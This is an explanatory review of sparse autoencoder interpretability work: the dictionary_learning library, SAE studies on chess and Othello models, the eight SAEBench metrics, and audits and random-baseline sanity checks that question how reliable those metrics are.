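
He concedes that dictionary_learning isn't optimized for large models. It can't spread a run over several GPUs and lacks the specialized GPU code in EleutherAI's library. SAELens has more features. SAELens can also store activations on disk, which makes it faster to try many settings on the same model, while EleutherAI's library computes them as needed, without using disk space. dictionary_learning can train several SAEs from one buffer, which gives it some of both advantages if the user chooses the settings in advance.

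The developers copied large parts of their TopK code from EleutherAI, so for TopK the two libraries are not independent checks on each other.

### SAEs on chess and Othello

For the board-game study, a NeurIPS 2024 poster, Karvonen and colleagues trained standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, on residual stream activations after the sixth of eight layers. The chess model was Karvonen's, and the Othello model came from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who had trained it on 20 million random games. For chess, the team used only activations from just before White's move, because the SAEs, like the probes, tended to represent pieces as "mine" and "yours."

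To turn a latent into a yes-or-no detector, they counted it as on when its strength exceeded a fraction t of its maximum. They tried ten values of t from 0 to 0.9. Coverage is then

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max F1(i, t; g)

where G is the list of board properties and the maximum is over all latents i and thresholds t.

Board reconstruction combines detectors. The team counted a property as present if any of its high-precision latents was on. The score is

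Reconstruction = (1/N) Σₓ max_t F1(predicted board, true board)

averaged over N positions from games not used to choose the latents. As written, this formula picks the best threshold separately for each position, with the answer already known, which can only raise the score. Empty squares don't count, so an SAE can't score well just by predicting an empty board.

| Othello, best result | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
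|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As in chess, the SAEs reconstruct the board far better than their coverage scores would suggest. This could be because a single concept is split across several latents. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and one latent fires in 40 of them and another in the 50 different ones, with neither firing when the knight is absent from f3. The better latent alone has an F1 of 0.67, but together they identify 90 of the positions, for an F1 of 0.95. An SAE can therefore contain most of the information about the board without having one latent that means "knight on f3." The lower coverage score is more relevant to researchers who hope to read one concept from each latent.

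Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained without it. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs, which need more computation but recovered more of the model's loss. The new metrics were highest for SAEs that reconstructed activations well with few latents, and these SAEs were also the easiest to interpret by hand. That agreement supports the metrics, although the same team chose the board properties and inspected the SAEs.

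### What the "check" latents detect

A latent can score perfectly on these metrics and still represent something else. Kutasov and Steinberg found an example when they examined the 30 "check" latents from the board-game study. They did the work in five days as their final project for ARENA, an AI safety course, and warn that there may be bugs.

Many of the latents were more specific than "check." Some depended on which piece was attacking the king or from what direction. These were precise, but each missed many cases of check. Others had no obvious explanation.

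Kutasov and Steinberg then set all 30 latents to 30 percent of their maximum strength. This made the model more likely to write "K," the letter that begins a king move, whether or not the player was in check. The latents therefore affect the model's choice of move. The edit also raised the probability of some characters that can't occur at that point in the notation, so it did more than signal check.

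Their last test casts doubt on the label. In PGN, a move that gives check ends in a plus sign. The sign is redundant, because the position already determines whether there is a check, and the model predicted the sign correctly about 97 percent of the time. But when Kutasov and Steinberg removed it from the text, the 30 latents almost never fired, so they seem to depend heavily on it. In normal games, the king is in check exactly when the last move ended in a plus sign, so we can't use an F1 score to distinguish latents that detect check from latents that detect the sign.

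Without the plus sign, the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from almost 100 percent to about 60 percent. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a bigger drop if the model had ignored the check, so it probably has other information about check that these latents miss. But the model has learned that check always comes with a plus sign, so leaving the sign out is evidence against check. Some of the drop may come from this conflict between the missing sign and the position, rather than an inability to track the board.

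### Who has reused the library

The SAEBench team used dictionary_learning to train its suite of more than 200 SAEs. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), who are outside the group of developers, applied it to images in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They copied the library into their own repository and replaced the text buffer with stored activations from image models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The SAE latents were much more likely than the original neurons to respond to a single concept. The team could also steer what LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, wrote about a picture by editing CLIP's activations through an SAE, without changing LLaVA itself.

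One study tested whether the nested dictionaries in Matryoshka SAEs go from general to specific. For each latent, the researchers took the plant and animal images that activated it most and checked how closely related the species were. The resulting hierarchy matched the biological one well, which is useful evidence for the method because biologists had drawn up their classification independently.

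In their copy, Pach and colleagues changed trainSAE to require a validation set, but the test they copied doesn't supply one and would now fail. Their p-annealing trainer also contains what looks like an inherited bug. Resampling is meant to give dead latents new weights, but the code writes those weights to a temporary array and leaves the SAE unchanged. Resampling is off by default and the standard trainer does it correctly, so the bug has probably affected few results.

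Another fork, by the GitHub user jkminder, adds crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on two models. A crosscoder represents both models' activations for the same token with one shared set of latents. Researchers can use it to look for concepts that appear in only one model. The fork's example compares Gemma-2-2B with its chat version at layer 13, where each model has 2,304 activation values per token. The fork also includes a BatchTopK crosscoder, which its developers introduced in their own paper, and tools for storing activations and sharing trained dictionaries.

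*From States to Dynamics*, a November 2026 paper on how an Othello model detects rule violations, cites the board-game study. Like that study, Zhang (2026) scores latents against known properties of Othello positions, but uses decision trees that can combine several properties. In the first layer, 58.1 percent of the latents matched such a combination with an F1 above 0.99. These latents came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates part of a layer's computation. Zhang trained it to preserve the model's predictions, while the trainers in dictionary_learning mainly minimize reconstruction error. Neither work clearly shows new use of the library.

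## SAEBench: what it measures and how reliable its scores are

For ordinary language, which has no true board position to check against, Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should use several metrics that measure what SAE users care about. SAEBench therefore runs eight evaluations.

### Running the suite

According to the package's page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, SAEBench can score any SAE that has an encode() function, a decode() function and a few settings. It loads SAEs from dictionary_learning and SAELens directly. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B, though saved activations can take up 100 GB of disk space. Two evaluations need outside access, one to an OpenAI model and the other to a biology dataset that users have to request.

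For an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the timing table in the SAEBench paper gives about 110 minutes on an RTX 3090, plus 152 minutes of setup that further SAEs can share. (The paper's text gives 65 and 107 minutes. Both figures are lower by exactly the 45 minutes that the table lists for one test, RAVEL, so the text probably predates it.)

Updates to other libraries can break the code or change its results, so the developers keep a branch, stable_paper_version, that pins every dependency and reproduces the paper's results. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, shows the published results and lets visitors plot one metric against another.

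### The eight metrics

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept ends up in more specific latents |
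| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but little else |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact |

RAVEL copies latent values from one word to another. For example, it copies some of the values for "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else stays the same.

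The absorption test uses first letters. A linear probe provides the direction for "starts with S," and the code measures how much each latent contributes to that direction. If the main "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the token "snake" and a "snake" latent contributes 3, the absorption score for that token is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The default settings count every other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction, so the score may include some accidental overlap.

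SCR automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person removes a bias from a classifier by deleting latents. In one SCR task, a classifier distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. It then makes mistakes on a balanced test set, which also includes female professors and male nurses.

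The code next finds the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero and tests the classifier again. The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. With invented values of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.92, the score is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, so the ablation has closed 60 percent of the gap. If the "gender" latents also carried information about profession, accuracy might instead fall to 0.56, for a score of −0.2.

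The division also magnifies noise. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.033.

TPP needs no biased dataset. The code trains a probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and architect, and deletes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the score is 0.18.

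Both tests can delete anywhere from a few latents to 500. The paper's main results use 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

### What the 2025 scores showed

The SAEBench team trained seven types of SAE at three widths and six levels of sparsity, on both Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The team used the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, for every SAE, so differences in training data can't explain differences between types.

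The Matryoshka SAE led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. In their post on the release, however, Karvonen and colleagues call it only "near best" on sparse probing. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher comparing only reconstruction and sparsity would have passed it over.

These results come from SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200. At higher L0, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage. Their lead on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

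Making SAEs wider improved their reconstructions and made individual latents easier to interpret. But absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most other types also did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a wide SAE splits a concept into many narrow latents, so deleting 20 of them no longer removes the concept. Wider SAEs of most types still did worse when they varied the number of latents deleted, which counts against the simpler explanation that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

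The team also warned that the tests that rely on labeled concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents, and that some of these tests are noisy. Many scores depend on sparsity, so a fair comparison requires testing SAEs at several L0 values. The team chose not to combine the metrics into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs (the standard type) seemed to have less absorption than newer types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption of all. They think the earlier ones scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

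Oddly, SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. The team cautioned that TPP isn't meant for comparing different models, since probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But that leaves less room for accuracy to drop, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score.

### Chanin's audit

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He tested sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that the developers added after the SAEBench paper. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its probes more carefully.

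He first measured reseed noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE was one of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 65,000 latents.

| Score | Mean | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
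| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The variation is the standard deviation as a share of the mean. The last column shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 95 percent level. It is about 3.93 times the standard deviation, a large multiplier because both scores are noisy and Chanin estimated the noise from only five runs.

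TPP looks even less reliable at 20 latents, the number used in the SAEBench paper. Its mean was 0.045 and its standard deviation 0.016, so two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.063 to be told apart reliably, which is more than the mean score. The variation is smaller for some SAEs. With 50 latents, it was only 7.3 percent on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 5.7 percent on one for Llama-3.1-8B.

People who run SAEBench normally don't see this variation, because Karvonen and colleagues designed the metrics to be deterministic. With a fixed seed, the code makes the same random choices and returns the same score every time, but that score still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. For the SAE in the table, one seed might always give a TPP score of 0.073 and another always 0.115.

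Scoring two SAEs with the same seed may cancel some of the noise, because both are tested on the same examples. Chanin's thresholds are based on independent seeds, so they may be too strict for this comparison. But another seed could still change which SAE scores higher.

In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics improved, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the code deleted 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when it deleted only 10.

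Chanin takes a falling score as a sign of a bad metric, but an SAE may not improve in every way as it trains. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that absorption increases with training time. Some of the drop in SCR could therefore reflect a real decline in the SAEs, especially since it didn't occur in the Matryoshka SAEs with 10 latents.

Chanin also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL. For the others, differences between training runs and checkpoints mostly obscured any difference between the variants. A researcher who compares two settings of the same SAE type may therefore prefer one only because its training run happened to score higher.

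The third test used artificial data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384, including hierarchies like "animal" and "dog." Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and checked whether each metric ranked them in the same order as their true quality. He measured true quality by how closely an SAE's directions matched the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

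For concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn, sparse probing had correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03, so its scores were almost unrelated to quality. SCR's correlation fell from 0.65 with 10 latents to −0.64 with 500.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features. Even with 10 latents deleted, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE may need only one or two latents to represent the unwanted concept. The code still deletes 10, and the others may include some that the classifier needs.

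Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The published scores seem reproducible. For another Gemma Scope SAE, his averages were within 0.012 of the SAEBench team's on every score he compared except SCR with 500 latents. A mistake in his setup is therefore unlikely to explain the problems.

### Which of the 2025 findings hold up

Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs come from SCR and TPP. The TPP result is weak evidence because TPP scores are noisy at 20 latents. The SCR lead is probably not seed noise. Karvonen and colleagues reported leads of 30 to 40 percent on SCR and absorption, and Chanin's figures imply that a difference of about 12 percent in SCR is enough to be reliable at 20 latents. However, it's unclear how much the lead reflects SAE quality.

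RAVEL is the most reliable of the audited metrics because it was very stable between seeds and could distinguish even similar SAEs. Sparse probing is less reliable because its scores fall in a narrow range, and when it uses one latent, a difference below 0.035 could be noise.

Chanin didn't audit the unlearning or absorption metrics. He left out absorption because he considered it a diagnostic for one specific failure, not a measure of overall quality. The absorption result may well be right, since Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption, but nobody has tested the absorption metric in the same way.

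The finding that wider SAEs separate concepts less well has weaker evidence behind it. That evidence comes mainly from SCR and absorption, and for Gemma Scope also from TPP. One of these metrics is unaudited, and Chanin recommends against using the other two. The evidence that width improves reconstruction and interpretability doesn't depend on these metrics.

Tests on artificial data support the overall finding on Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs matched the true features best, despite poor reconstructions. Hierarchies in the data might favor them, but they stayed ahead when the researchers varied the hierarchy's depth. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Chanin also worked on SAEBench.

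The same study tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. They had the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. Chanin had seen the same pattern in 2025, when he trained such SAEs on language models and scored them with SAEBench. SAEBench and the artificial data therefore tend to agree on large differences between SAE types.

Even metrics that did well in the audit can fail to detect that an SAE's latents have the wrong directions. Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. The SAE's scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because these metrics depend only on when latents fire, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A researcher who wants to use an SAE to edit a model should therefore not rely on sae-probes alone.

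### Random baselines and supervised probes

Researchers have also asked whether high scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionary_learning but kept parts of them random. They compared these with normal SAEs, partly using SAEBench's versions of sparse probing and RAVEL.

Korznikov and colleagues report in their main results that the baselines came close to the normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

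How surprising this is depends on the baseline. The most successful one, Soft-Frozen, starts with random directions and lets each move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or higher. Each direction can therefore gain a component of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 pointing anywhere perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these latents can learn a great deal.

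SAEs with frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs at the same sparsity levels. This gap is far larger than the seed noise Chanin measured. On sparse probing with one latent, both kinds of SAE scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. But sparse probing doesn't use the directions, and the encoder it does use was still trained.

Fixing the encoder instead is a harder test for sparse probing, but the score fell only to 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Chanin's control, an SAE with entirely random weights, did clearly worse than a real SAE on all six metrics he audited, but it still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, against 0.881 for the real one, so a respectable-looking score may be close to what random weights can produce.

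The sae-probes metric is based on 2025 work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues. As Chanin summarizes it, they found that probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have hoped that an SAE would help in these conditions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on their artificial data suggest that the SAEs themselves cause at least part of the gap. Language models may not store every concept as a direction, in which case no SAE could find them all, but every feature in the artificial data is a direction by construction. The best SAEs still reached an average F1 of only about 0.88 on this data, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. These SAEs had fewer latents than the data had features, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on real models.

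Neither comparison tests whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has labeled. SAEBench measures this ability only indirectly, because most of its tests start from concepts that people have already chosen.
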